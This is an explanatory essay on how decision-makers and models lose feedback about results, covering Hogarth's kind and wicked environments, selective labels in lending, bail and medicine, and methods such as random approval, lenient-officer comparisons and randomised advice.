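# How decision-makers lose sight of results in AI-assisted decisions, and how feedback can be restored

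## The path from a decision to news of its result

Outcome feedback is information about what happened after a decision, given to whoever made it. A doctor who never hears how patients fared cannot tell a good treatment from a useless one, and the same problem affects lenders, hiring departments and models that score applicants. Psychologists and organisation theorists developed the basic ideas from the 1970s onwards, mostly without considering AI. These ideas also apply to AI-assisted decisions, in which a person has a model's prediction or recommendation when deciding.

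*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) uses the example of a personnel manager who hires candidates who score above 10 on a test and rejects the rest. A year later, most of the hires are doing well. The manager still can't tell whether the test works, because nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have performed. If eight in ten applicants could do the job, about eight in ten hires would also turn out well if the manager chose them at random.

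Few managers seem troubled by this. *Why don't they learn*, a commentary on hiring practice, suggests that managers probably assume each rejection was correct, and so accumulate many decisions that look right only because nobody could check them. It responds to *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, in which Highhouse argued that people resist tests and structured interviews because they believe job performance can be predicted almost perfectly. A long run of unchecked rejections would help sustain that belief.

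### Seven steps

A result can improve a later decision only if several things happen in order. This sequence is the return path, and it can break at any point.

1. Someone records the decision and what they expected to follow from it. Without a record, people compare the result with a memory. Lawyers usually find out how their cases end. Yet when researchers asked lawyers to state a goal for a case and their confidence of reaching it, as *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) reports, the lawyers were overconfident, and their calibration was no better with more years of practice. (Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of the events given 80%, about 80% happen.) A plausible reason is that lawyers do not ordinarily write such numbers down.

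2. The outcome occurs. Sometimes the decision itself prevents it. A customer cannot default on a loan that the bank never granted, to take an example from *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026); data with this gap go by the name of selective labels.

3. Someone observes the outcome. Managers see when an employee falls short of the assigned work, but as Hogarth and colleagues point out, they are unlikely to see how much more an employee who finished it could have done.

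4. Someone links the outcome to the decision that led to it. This gets harder when results come late and there was more than one adviser. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) put people in a game with one AI for defence and another for offence. A player in that position who does badly has to work out which of the two to trust less, and can easily pick the wrong one.

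5. The news reaches the decision-maker. A hospital's billing office may know of every readmission while the doctor who discharged the patients hears of none. Some organisations have arrangements that stop the reactions of affected people from changing the system that decided, which Dan Davies calls accountability sinks.

6. The decision-maker interprets the news. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe "superstitious learning", in which people have a compelling sense of having learned something but have the connection between action and outcome wrong. In very good times only an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure, so a firm grows attached to whatever it happened to be doing. Leaders, they add, tend to credit successes to themselves and put failures down to other people or to outside forces.

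7. The next decision changes. It may not, because the person who learned something has no freedom to act on it. Schulz (2001), summarising work by March and Olsen from 1975, gives the case of rigid bureaucratic rules that keep people from changing what they do. Rules are not the only obstacle. Daniel Kahneman's team in the Israeli army assessed candidates for officer training and received regular reports on how the soldiers later performed. The reports showed, as JL recounts in *The illusion of validity*, that the team's ability to predict performance was negligible. Kahneman later wrote that knowing this did nothing to the team's confidence in its judgments of individual soldiers.

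A result can change a later decision only if all seven steps work, so moderate losses compound. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than half of all results would lead to a changed decision (0.9 to the seventh power is about 0.48). These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest why fixing a single step so often disappoints. For example, getting appraisal data faster doesn't help a manager judge the candidates they rejected, because those candidates never did the job and have no appraisals.

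### What counts as outcome feedback

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) describes outcome feedback in experiments as the correct response, shown after each case. The paper distinguishes this from AI explanations, which help a person understand how a model arrived at its output. The difference matters because an explanation usually arrives with the advice, before the person knows whether the advice is right, and wrong advice can come with a plausible explanation. Explanations are also much easier to supply than outcome feedback. A survey by Lai and colleagues, cited in the paper, covered 124 studies of human–AI decision making and found that only 6 gave participants outcome feedback.

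Comments on procedure don't tell decision-makers about results. A personnel manager who hears from a reviewer that two interviews skipped the standard questions still doesn't know how the hires performed. There is a respectable argument for judging decisions by procedure, because outcomes depend partly on things nobody controls. A surgeon can choose the right operation and still lose the patient. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) see much merit in this argument, but they note that judging a process is complex and requires a correct picture of the task. If a hiring test predicts nothing, a reviewer who checks only that the manager administered it properly will still approve every decision. Procedural review therefore cannot replace a long run of outcomes, which is good evidence about the rule behind the decisions even though a single outcome is weak evidence about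 one decision.

Blame is easy to confuse with feedback because both follow bad results. A bank can reprimand a loan officer for a quarter's losses without saying which loans failed. The officer may learn to lend less, but learns nothing else about lending. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can get feedback without any penalty by looking out of the window the next morning.

People can also blame the adviser for a bad outcome. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared an assistant that recommended choices with another that prompted people to reflect on their own reasoning. People who used the recommending assistant seemed satisfied when the outcome was good and blamed the assistant when it was bad. One interpretation in the paper is that they felt less ownership of the decision. A person who reacts this way learns the outcome but may never ask whether accepting the recommendation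 was reasonable at the time.

### Three learners

"Whoever made the decision" can mean a person, an organisation or a model. Each of them changes in its own way.

A person learns by changing beliefs and habits, while an organisation learns by changing its routines. Levitt and March include rules, procedures, strategies and technologies among these routines, which can survive the departure of the people who devised them. New staff then inherit the lesson without its history. A recruiter who joins a firm that interviews nobody below a score of 10 may have no idea what experience, if any, led to that number. Kim writes in *The Link between Individual and Organizational Learning* that organisations can learn independently of any specific individual, but not of all individuals. Lessons can also fail to pass from individuals to the organisation. Schulz's summary includes the case of a staff unit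 that develops a powerful new solution which the rest of the organisation never implements.

A model can draw on outcomes only if its developers train it on records that contain them, or if someone adds them to the material it works from. Using the model does not by itself supply this information.

Suppose an employer screens applicants with a model bought from a vendor, and one of the hires leaves after two months. The hire's supervisor knows why, but the recruiter has moved on to the next vacancy and never hears about the departure. The personnel department counts it in the annual turnover figure, which may lead the board to tighten a rule. The vendor's model doesn't change unless the employer sends the vendor a record of the departure.

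Outcomes can also reach the model but not the people who rely on it. Suppose the employer sends the vendor two years of appraisals, and the vendor uses them to retrain the model. The recruiters don't see the appraisals, and they keep using the model as before without knowing that the quality of its advice has changed. Anyone who claims that "the system gets feedback" should therefore say whether the model, its users or both get it.

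The algorithm and the person using it also affect each other. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that tells a person, such as a doctor, which information to use but makes no prediction itself. The doctor interprets that information through beliefs that may be inaccurate, and learns from repeated cases. The algorithm therefore has to account for how well the doctor can interpret a test result, as well as how informative the result is in principle.

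### Kind and wicked environments

Robin Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" learning environments in 2001. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links outcomes directly to the judgments or actions behind them. Feedback in a wicked environment is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth's example of a kind environment, quoted in the blog post *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), is the meteorologist's. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* provides some evidence consistent with this example, reporting that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers all receive regular feedback on their judgments and show little or no overconfidence.

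His wicked example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century with a reputation for spotting typhoid fever early. The physician believed that the disease showed on the tongue, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his forecast, which always came true. He was carrying the infection from mouth to mouth on his hands. Every step of the return path seemed to work, because he saw the outcomes promptly and they matched his forecasts, but they had nothing to do with his skill at diagnosis.

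Hogarth and colleagues later made the distinction more exact by asking how closely the information in the setting where a person learns (L) matches the information in the target setting where the person applies the lesson (T). The personnel manager appears in all six of their cases, of which A and B are kind and C to F are wicked.

In Case A, L and T match perfectly. Test scores correlate 1.0 with job performance among both past and new candidates, so the manager can predict performance without error. This does not happen in practice. Case B adds random error, so the points on a plot of performance against score form an ellipse instead of a line. The manager will be wrong about individual candidates but right about the general relation.

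In Case C, L is only a part of T. The manager has performance data only for people who scored above 10, but also has to make decisions about people who scored below. Learners can create this gap themselves, through what Denrell and March call the hot stove effect. For example, a manager drops a new process because it goes badly at first, and so never finds out whether the bad start was typical. A manager is more likely to correct an overly good first impression, because they keep using the process.

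Case D is the reverse, with T only a part of L. The local university lowers its admission standards, highly qualified graduates stop appearing among the applicants, and the manager does not notice the change. All the earlier feedback was accurate, but it describes a pool of applicants that no longer exists. A model trained on the old applicants would have the same problem.

In Case E, L and T overlap, but what the manager sees is systematically distorted. The people who scored above 10 get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which improves their performance, and the manager credits the test. This case covers the typhoid physician and self-fulfilling predictions in general. Hogarth and colleagues also include a manager who has the problems of both C and D, with no data on low scorers and an applicant pool that has changed without the manager noticing.

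In Case F, L and T have nothing in common because the manager judges candidates by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance. The case fits the scheme a little awkwardly, since a manager who recorded appearance and later performance would see no relationship between them and could discover the mistake from ordinary feedback. The fault seems to lie at least as much with the manager as with the environment.

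With enough noise, predictions in a kind environment such as Case B can be worse than in some wicked ones, including Case C. Kind and wicked environments differ in whether more experience helps. In Case B, random error averages out over many cases, but in Case C the manager could hire another thousand people with scores above 10 and still have no observations of anyone who scored below that.

People rarely make a mental correction for missing cases. Hogarth and colleagues argue that people assume by default that what they have seen matches what they will face. This assumption is simple, and a rough answer is often enough. Even someone who knows that cases are missing has no clear rule for how to adjust for them.

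The framework covers only the information available to a learner. Hogarth and colleagues say that it does not explain why people attend to irrelevant information, or how they combine the relevant pieces, for instance by adding quantities they should multiply. They consider a kind environment necessary but not sufficient for accurate intuition. Einhorn and Hogarth describe one way people fail to make full use of good information. People tend to store outcomes as counts of how often something happened, but to turn a count into a probability they would also have to track how often it did not happen, which takes more attention and memory.

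People also leave useful information unread. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, asked participants to judge from five cues whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could consult the predictions of a statistical equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly. Participants seldom did so, performed worse than the equation, and were highly overconfident.

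## Refusals whose results are never seen

A lender who refuses an application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Let D be the decision, with D = 1 for an approval and D = 0 for a refusal, and let Y be the outcome, with Y = 1 if the applicant repays. The lender observes Y only when D = 1. In machine learning, the outcome a model learns to predict is called a label, so the lender's records are said to have selective labels.

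Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) coined the term "selective labels" in *The Selective Labels Problem*, where the main example is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the defendant is free in the meantime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that bail is messier than a loan approval because a judge may set bail and the defendant may still stay in jail, unable to pay it. Employers likewise don't see how the applicants they turn down would have performed. In medicine, the decision is whether to order a test, and only tested patients get a definite diagnosis. Medical statisticians have long called this verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on heart disease, traces it to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. Some medical datasets count untested patients as healthy, which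 *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) tries to correct for. In these datasets, a group of patients that doctors test less often will look healthier than it is.

### One thousand loan applications

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender, which approves 600 of them, and 540 of those repay. The repayment rate among approved applicants is 90%. The rate among all 1,000 could be as low as 54%, if none of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, or as high as 94%, if all of them would have. Without further assumptions, the lender can't tell from its records which figure in that range is more likely.

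Now suppose that 70% of the refused applicants would have repaid. The full results, which nobody at the lender can see, would then be as follows.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (outcome seen) | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Refused (outcome unseen) | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| All applicants | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The lender sees the 60 defaults as missed payments and write-offs, but never sees that 280 of the people it refused would have repaid. If it assumes that every refusal was right, it will count 940 correct decisions out of 1,000 (540 good loans and 400 refusals), when the true number is 660 (540 good loans and 120 justified refusals).

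Refusing all 400 applicants may still make commercial sense, even though 280 of them would have repaid. If the lender needs 80% of borrowers to repay to break even, it would lose money by approving everyone. It could gain only by approving the better risks among them, and it can't learn who they are because it never sees whether the people it refuses would have repaid.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student, when he consulted for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. He could easily check the cases where the model would have refused a loan that the loan officers made, because the company knew how those loans turned out. He couldn't check the cases where the model would have approved someone the officers refused, because there was no loan. D'Amour also points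 out that the errors a lender can see mostly cost the lender money, while the errors it can't see mostly hurt applicants.

This gives a lender a reason to become too strict. Suppose a manager judges loan officers by their default rate, and the officers respond by refusing another 100 applicants, of whom 70 would have repaid. The default rate among approved applicants falls from 10% (60 of 600) to 6% (30 of 500). The officers' record improves, but the number of refused applicants who would have repaid rises from 280 to 350.

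### Why more loans of the same kind do not help

The range from 54% to 94% is 40 points wide because the lender refused 40% of applicants. If 100,000 people applied and the lender approved and collected at the same rates, the range would not change. As in Hogarth's Case C, the extra loans would make the 90% figure for approved applicants much more precise but provide no information about those the lender refused.

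A model trained on the lender's records has the same limitation. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, express it with two probabilities. The lender wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a person with recorded features X will repay. The records yield P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance that such a person will repay given that an officer approved them. The model will still score every refused applicant, but its scores for people unlike anyone the officers approved are extrapolations.

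Retraining can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies settings, such as lending, where publishing a model also changes the population it scores. In a simple example with a one-parameter model, the measured error on accepted cases keeps falling as the parameter rises. Training only on those cases would therefore raise the parameter to its permitted maximum, with no outcomes from refused applicants to counteract the increase.

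Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. If officers approved one in four applicants with irregular incomes, each approved applicant of that kind counts as four. This works only if every applicant had some chance of approval, since weighting cannot make up for people who never appear in the sample. The record must also include every factor that both influenced the officer's decision and helps predict repayment.

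De-Arteaga and her co-authors argue that, under selective labels, the condition that every case has some chance of approval rarely holds, because experts always refuse the clearest cases. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so no one can observe what they would have done if released.

The condition about the record fails whenever the officer knew something that isn't in the data. Suppose the officer interviews 200 applicants with the same income and credit score, approves 100 and refuses the other 100, many of whom mentioned that they were about to lose their jobs. Ninety of the approved applicants repay. A model that uses only income and credit score will predict a 90% repayment rate for the refused applicants too, which is almost certainly too high. If the officer had refused people for their accents instead, 90% might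 be about right. The model's developers can't tell from the data which of these happened.

*Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) points out that doctors, too, can see things the dataset may not contain, such as how ill a patient looks or how much pain they are in. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows formally that when human decision-makers saw more than was recorded, the data can only narrow a comparison between them and an algorithm to a range. A single figure requires the two conditions above.

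### How a refusal sustains itself

So far the lender's rule has stayed fixed, but lenders usually revise their rules based on results. Missing outcomes then cause a further problem. The lender can correct a rule that wrongly approves some applicants, because it sees them default, but it never sees that applicants it refused would have repaid, so it doesn't correct those mistakes.

People and organisations often seem to dislike risk and change. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) offers the hot stove effect as an explanation, where observers tend to cite temperament or culture. People drop whatever starts badly, so they never find out whether the bad start was typical. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones as well.

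Suppose the lender tests new groups of customers, such as taxi drivers or recent graduates, by making ten loans to each, and stops lending to any group with three or more defaults. A group that repays 90% of the time has about a 7% chance of failing this test, and the lender would then never learn that rejecting it was a mistake. A group that repays only 70% of the time has about a 38% chance of passing, but the lender would then keep lending to it, see the defaults, and correct the mistake.

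This can happen even if the lender doesn't stop altogether. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the argument to learners who choose an option less often once they think it is inferior. A lender who makes five loans a year to a group it distrusts and 500 to a group it trusts will find out much sooner if it has overrated the second group than if it has underrated the first.

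Automated systems can refuse whole groups of people and never see the results. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) considers a system that repeatedly fits a model to the available outcomes, uses the model to approve or refuse new applicants, and adds the outcomes of the approved ones to its data. The system censors a group if, without outside intervention, it never observes an outcome for anyone in the group during its deployment. Retraining doesn't help, since each new model learns from data that the earlier models selected.

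Censoring can start in several ways. The original data may leave a group out, as happened in the United States when lenders refused people from certain, often Black, neighbourhoods. In one simulation, the starting data misrepresented a group that made up 15% of the population, and the system kept refusing its members through every round of retraining. Noisy records can also start censoring, because the risk of lending to someone with a thin credit history looks uncertain, and uncertainty leads to refusal. A temporary policy change can have the same effect. In another simulation, the approval rule was tightened once, and every later model refused the affected group. Finally, the meaning of the data can change, for instance when a lender stops verifying home ownership but leaves it in the model.

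The usual performance measures don't show this problem, because developers calculate them only from the outcomes they have. In these simulations, the score on the collected data didn't show what was happening to the missing group. Some censored groups really would default, and refusing them does the lender no harm. But justified and unjustified refusals look the same in the data. A refusal can also make the applicant's next refusal more likely, since people without loans can't build a credit history. About 26 million American consumers have no credit history.

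### Approving some refusals at random

The most direct fix is for the lender to approve a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse and see how many repay. If it samples 20 of the 400 and the true repayment rate is 70%, about 14 will repay, and the estimate will have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. A sample of 100 reduces the margin to about 9 points, but the expected number of defaults rises from 6 to 30.

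Even the small sample narrows the lender's range from 54–94% to roughly 74–90%. Refused applicants make up 40% of the total, so an error of 20 points about them is an error of 8 points about all applicants.

But the lender can't learn whom to approve from twenty loans. Suppose 200 of the 400 would repay at a rate of 90% and the other 200 at 50%. A sample of 100 would include about 50 people from each group, enough to tell the groups apart, but a sample of 20 would include only about ten from each, and the margins of error would overlap.

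The method assumes that the draw is random, that the chosen applicants accept the offer, and that the lender treats them like any other borrower. If officers watch the trial loans more closely than usual, the results may not hold for ordinary loans. The lender also has to wait for the loans to be repaid or default, and by then different kinds of people may be applying.

A random sample of refusals can miss a small group entirely. If a censored group accounts for 20 of the 400 refusals, a random sample of 20 has about a 35% chance of containing none of its members. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* therefore also considers a weighted lottery that gives the lowest-scoring applicants the best chance of approval, because the system is least likely to approve them otherwise. This finds censored groups faster, but if the model is right, it also favors the applicants who are most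 likely to default.

An alternative to the lottery is to tell refused applicants what they could change to get approved, which is called recourse. In the same paper's experiments, recourse did best when the feature applicants changed affects repayment. Paying off an existing debt, for example, probably does. If the feature is only correlated with repayment, applicants can change their score without becoming more able to repay, so the paper suggests combining recourse with random approval when nobody knows which features affect repayment.

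A lender can also choose which applicants receive its trial loans. *Hidden Tails* (2026) studies the average loss in the worst cases, which may matter more to a lender than the average loss overall. It calculates the lowest and highest values of this worst-case average that are consistent with the known outcomes, and identifies where collecting more outcomes would narrow the gap between them.

### Being lenient first and strict later

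A fixed lottery doesn't adjust to how much the lender already knows. The lender learns far less from the thousandth loan to an untried group than from the first. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, worked out how a decision-maker should balance the losses from learning against later gains. When all applicants look alike, the best policy is to accept them only while the estimated success rate is above a threshold, which rises as outcomes accumulate.

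If the lender again breaks even at an 80% repayment rate, it should begin by lending to a group whose estimated rate is somewhat below 80%, because the estimate may be wrong, and if the group turns out to be good, lending to it would be profitable for years. After a few hundred loans, the estimate is unlikely to change, so the lender should require a rate close to 80%. If applicants fall into a limited number of types, the lender runs a separate policy of this kind for each. For continuous features such as income, Wei replaces the simple count with a model's prediction and an estimate of its uncertainty.

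The policy depends on applicants continuing to come and on the lender staying in business long enough to profit from what it learns. It costs money early on, which may be hard to defend to a manager who looks at this year's defaults. It also doesn't eliminate the hot stove effect, because once the lender stops approving a group, it sees no new outcomes from that group and has no reason to start again. A good group with very bad luck at the start can still be refused permanently, but the early leniency makes this less likely.

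### Learning from lenient officers

Many organisations can't or won't approve people at random, but already have a process with a similar effect. Applications often go to whichever officer is free, and some officers approve more often than others.

Suppose the lender's 1,000 applications went at random to two officers, 500 each. The lenient officer approved 400, of whom 350 repaid. The strict officer approved 200, of whom 190 repaid. Together they account for the 600 approvals and 540 repayments. The lender now wants to know whether a model would do better than the strict officer. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which works like this:

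1. Take the lenient officer's 400 approvals, whose outcomes the lender knows.
2. Have the model rank these 400 people by predicted risk.
3. Refuse the riskiest 200 on paper. This leaves 200 approvals out of 500, which is the strict officer's approval rate.
4. Count the defaults among the remaining 200 and divide by 500.

If 4 of the remaining borrowers defaulted, the model's failure rate is 0.8% of all applications. The strict officer's rate is 2%, from 10 defaults in 500 applications. The model would have made fewer bad loans at the same approval rate, and no one had to guess an unseen outcome to calculate this.

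*The Selective Labels Problem* reports that the method was useful for comparing human decisions with machine predictions in tests on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The method depends on random assignment and on real differences in leniency. It can't show how the model would perform at approval rates above the most lenient officer's 80%. It also becomes less reliable if the model would have approved many of the people that officer refused, or if that officer handled few cases.

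The same two officers can help answer the original question of how many applicants would repay. Of the lenient officer's 500 applicants, between 350 and 450 would repay, or 70% to 90%. Because applicants were assigned at random, this percentage range applies to all 1,000 of them, and it is half as wide as the original range. Economists call the assigned officer an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome.

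To get a single figure instead of a range, the lender has to extrapolate to an imaginary officer who approves everybody. This example assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. The 200 applicants approved by the strict officer repaid at 95%, and the further 200 whom only the lenient officer would approve repaid at 80% (350 minus 190 is 160). If the last 100 also repay at 80%, the overall rate is 86%. If the rate keeps falling along a straight line, the last 100 repay at about 69% and the overall rate is about 84%. Neither assumption is unreasonable, but both estimates are a little higher than the true figure in this example, which is 82%.

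*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses random assignment to several decision-makers in this way to train models, and sets out the conditions under which it works. One condition is that the officer affects repayment only through the decision to approve, which is easy to break in lending because a lenient officer may also hand out smaller loans. The method is also unfair to some applicants, since it needs officers who treat similar people differently. A manager who makes the officers consistent will remove the differences that provide the evidence.

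### Randomising the advice instead of the approval

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) avoid both problems by leaving every decision to a human and randomising only whether the human sees the AI's advice. The refused applicants' outcomes remain hidden, but the hidden part cancels out when one compares decisions made with the advice to those made without it.

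Suppose officers decide 1,000 applications without advice, with the results already described (540 borrowers repay and 60 default), and another 1,000 with advice. In the advised group they approve 650 people, of whom 580 repay and 70 default. Let R be the number in each group who would repay if approved. Nobody knows R, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Without advice, officers make 60 bad loans and refuse R − 540 good borrowers. With advice, they make 70 bad loans and refuse R − 580 good borrowers. The advised group therefore has 10 more bad loans and 40 fewer good borrowers refused, or 30 fewer errors in total, whatever R is.

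They applied the method to interim data on 1,891 bail hearings from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At some hearings, chosen at random, the judge received a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, which consists of risk scores calculated from age and criminal history. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 75% after the judge saw it. The advice did not significantly change the misclassification rate. Following the recommendations automatically would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, partly because the formula recommended cash bail for more people who would not have reoffended.

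The method requires that the advice affect the outcome only through the decision. It fails if, for example, a judge tells a defendant about a bad risk score and the defendant behaves differently as a result. The method also shows only whether advice helps. The lender in the example learns that advice prevents 30 errors per thousand, but still doesn't know whether it turned away 280 good borrowers or 28.

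For a model acting alone, the method gives a range for how its errors compare with the officers'. D'Amour explains that the uncertainty comes entirely from people the humans refused but the model would have approved. With 150 such people in a thousand, the model could make up to 150 fewer errors than the officers on these cases or up to 150 more. Pooling both groups of the trial can narrow this range further, because one group may reveal more repayments and the other more defaults. Lakkaraju and colleagues had suggested a comparison with the most lenient decision-maker alone, which gives a wider range.

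### Filling the gap with outside knowledge

The remaining methods collect no new outcomes. They use something that people already know, or think they know, about the missing cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues use agreement among experts. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is available for every case. Where the predicted chance of approval is below a small cut-off (5% in their experiments), they treat the experts' unanimous refusal as a bad outcome and add these cases to the training data. In the lending example, if officers always refuse applicants with an ongoing bankruptcy, a model trained on this data learns to predict that such applicants will default.

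One study tested a model on 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The outcome was whether a child went into care within 730 days. The study added dismissed reports to the training data when workers were nearly unanimous about them. On the real data, this made no difference to overall performance, probably because there were few such reports. On partly artificial data with many of them, a model trained only on observed outcomes did very badly on these reports, and testing it on observed outcomes alone did not reveal the problem. A later study of child maltreatment screening, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), found that combining expert judgments with outcomes improved precision for risks that the workers recognised and the outcome measure missed.

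This approach assumes that experts who agree are right, but they may agree because they share a prejudice, as loan officers did when they all refused applicants from Black neighbourhoods. The method would then record that prejudice in the data as fact, so it is safest where someone can explain the agreement by something other than prejudice.

Experts can also guess individual outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies the prediction of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observable outcome. It scores models as usual on patients whose outcome is certain and uses experts' guesses for the rest. The guesses are imperfect and may share the biases of the original decisions, but without them the evaluation would have to leave out patients whose outcome is uncertain.

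Balachandar and her co-authors use the rate of a disease in the whole population to work out how common it must be among untested people. In their study of 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. Published statistics suggested a rate of 2% for all the women, which implies about 1% for those who weren't tested. The full model also assumes that at least one feature, such as height, affects who gets tested only through the risk of disease. In simulations, both the overall rate and this assumption generally made the estimates more precise, and on the real data the estimated risks predicted diagnoses.

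A lender could do the same if it knew that 82% of all such applicants repay. Subtracting the 540 approved applicants who repaid from 820 leaves 280 good borrowers among the 400 refused. But a small error in the outside figure causes a larger error in the estimate for refused applicants. If the true overall rate is 80%, they would repay at 65% instead of 70%. Prevalence figures exist for many diseases, but a lender would probably find it harder to get a reliable figure for people whom no lender has approved.

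### Fairness when half the evidence is missing

Missing outcomes can also hide unfairness between groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, ICML 2026) proves that a policy can look perfectly fair among accepted people and be unfair overall. The clearest case is equality of opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. A lender who checks only approved applicants will always find perfect equality, because the approval rate among them is 100% in every group.

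A lender can use a model to predict the missing outcomes, but the model's errors can distort comparisons between groups. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in each group's estimated repayment ability equals its refusal rate multiplied by the model's average error on its refused applicants. The error in the measured gap is the difference between the two groups' errors. Suppose the lender refuses 20% of one group and 50% of another, and the model underestimates repayment by 10 points among refused applicants in both. The estimate is then 2 points too low for the first group and 5 points too low for the second, so the measured gap is off by 3 points even though the model is equally wrong about refused applicants in both groups.

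Their algorithm, SELLF, penalises both the measured gap and policies that make accepted and refused applicants too different. It approves some riskier applicants to get better evidence for its predictions about the rest. They tested it in a simulated loan market where a borrower's credit score rises after a repayment and falls after a default. Four standard algorithms that used only accepted cases ended with gaps in opportunity of 0.30 to 0.41. SELLF's gap was 0.03, similar to the 0.05 of an algorithm with access to all the true outcomes.

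However, SELLF's fairness reduced profit by roughly three-fifths. Starting from 1,000 units of money, SELLF ended with about 1,246 and the standard algorithms with about 1,625. In a simulation of school admissions, no algorithm reduced the gap to the target of 0.05. All these results come from simulations built partly on real data, and the theory holds only if everyone who might be refused also had some earlier chance of being accepted. According to the paper, trying out a policy to learn from it may not be feasible where the stakes are high.

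### Who bears the risk of a random approval

When a trial loan to a refused applicant goes bad, the lender loses money, but the borrower can end up with debts and a worse credit record. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* notes that borrowers may take a loan offer as a sign that the lender expects them to be able to repay. The lender has made no such judgment about applicants it picks at random from those it refused. It could tell these applicants that, and could write off a default without reporting it. Smaller loans would also limit the damage, though the lender would then learn only how people repay small loans.

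Bail is a harder case because the people at risk include strangers. If a court released high-risk defendants at random and one of them attacked somebody, the victim would have had no say in the experiment and nothing to gain from it. This seems a good enough reason to rule out random release for defendants whom judges consider dangerous. The argument is much weaker for defendants jailed over concerns that they might miss a court date.

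Random testing in medicine is often easy to defend when it requires only a blood sample, but hard when it requires a biopsy. Withholding treatment at random raises separate questions. In child protection, investigating a family at random intrudes on people against whom there may be no real suspicion.

An organisation that decides against random approval still exposes people to risk. The 280 good borrowers are refused because the lender doesn't know they would repay, and they didn't consent to that risk either. Where cases go to whichever officer or judge is free, chance already affects some people's outcomes, and using the resulting records adds no new risk for them. It makes sense to start with those records and to reserve random approval for decisions where a wrong approval does limited harm, mostly to people who have agreed to take part. Appeals can also provide some evidence about refusals,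 but only for the people who choose to appeal.

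## Actions that change the result they were based on

A New York physician felt his patients' tongues for signs of typhoid. His predictions were always right because his hands were spreading the disease. Lewis Thomas, the medical writer from whom Hogarth and colleagues take the story, thought him a more effective carrier than Typhoid Mary. Unlike the lender who never learns what became of refused applicants, the physician saw all of his results, but they were misleading. Seeing more patients would only have made him more confident. He needed to compare them with similar patients whose tongues he had not touched. If few of those patients had developed typhoid, he might have suspected that he was spreading it.

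### Predictions that cause or prevent the outcome

A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted event more likely, and a self-defeating prediction makes it less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, gives a hospital example of each. If a model forecasts that a patient will die, doctors who believe the forecast may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Another model forecasts readmission after discharge, and a high score prompts the hospital to arrange follow-up care, which may prevent readmission.

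Both effects distort the evidence of a model's accuracy. A wrong forecast of death looks right once the patient has died, and a correct warning of readmission looks like a false alarm if follow-up care prevents it. The hospital wants to prevent the readmissions its model forecasts, so it is hard to judge the model by how often those forecasts come true.

### A patient alert that works

Suppose a model estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating and alerts doctors when the risk is above 50%. In one year it flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the 60 cases. The records then show 100 alerts and 20 deteriorations. The model's precision, the share of flagged patients who would have deteriorated without treatment, was 60%, but calculating it from the records gives 20%.

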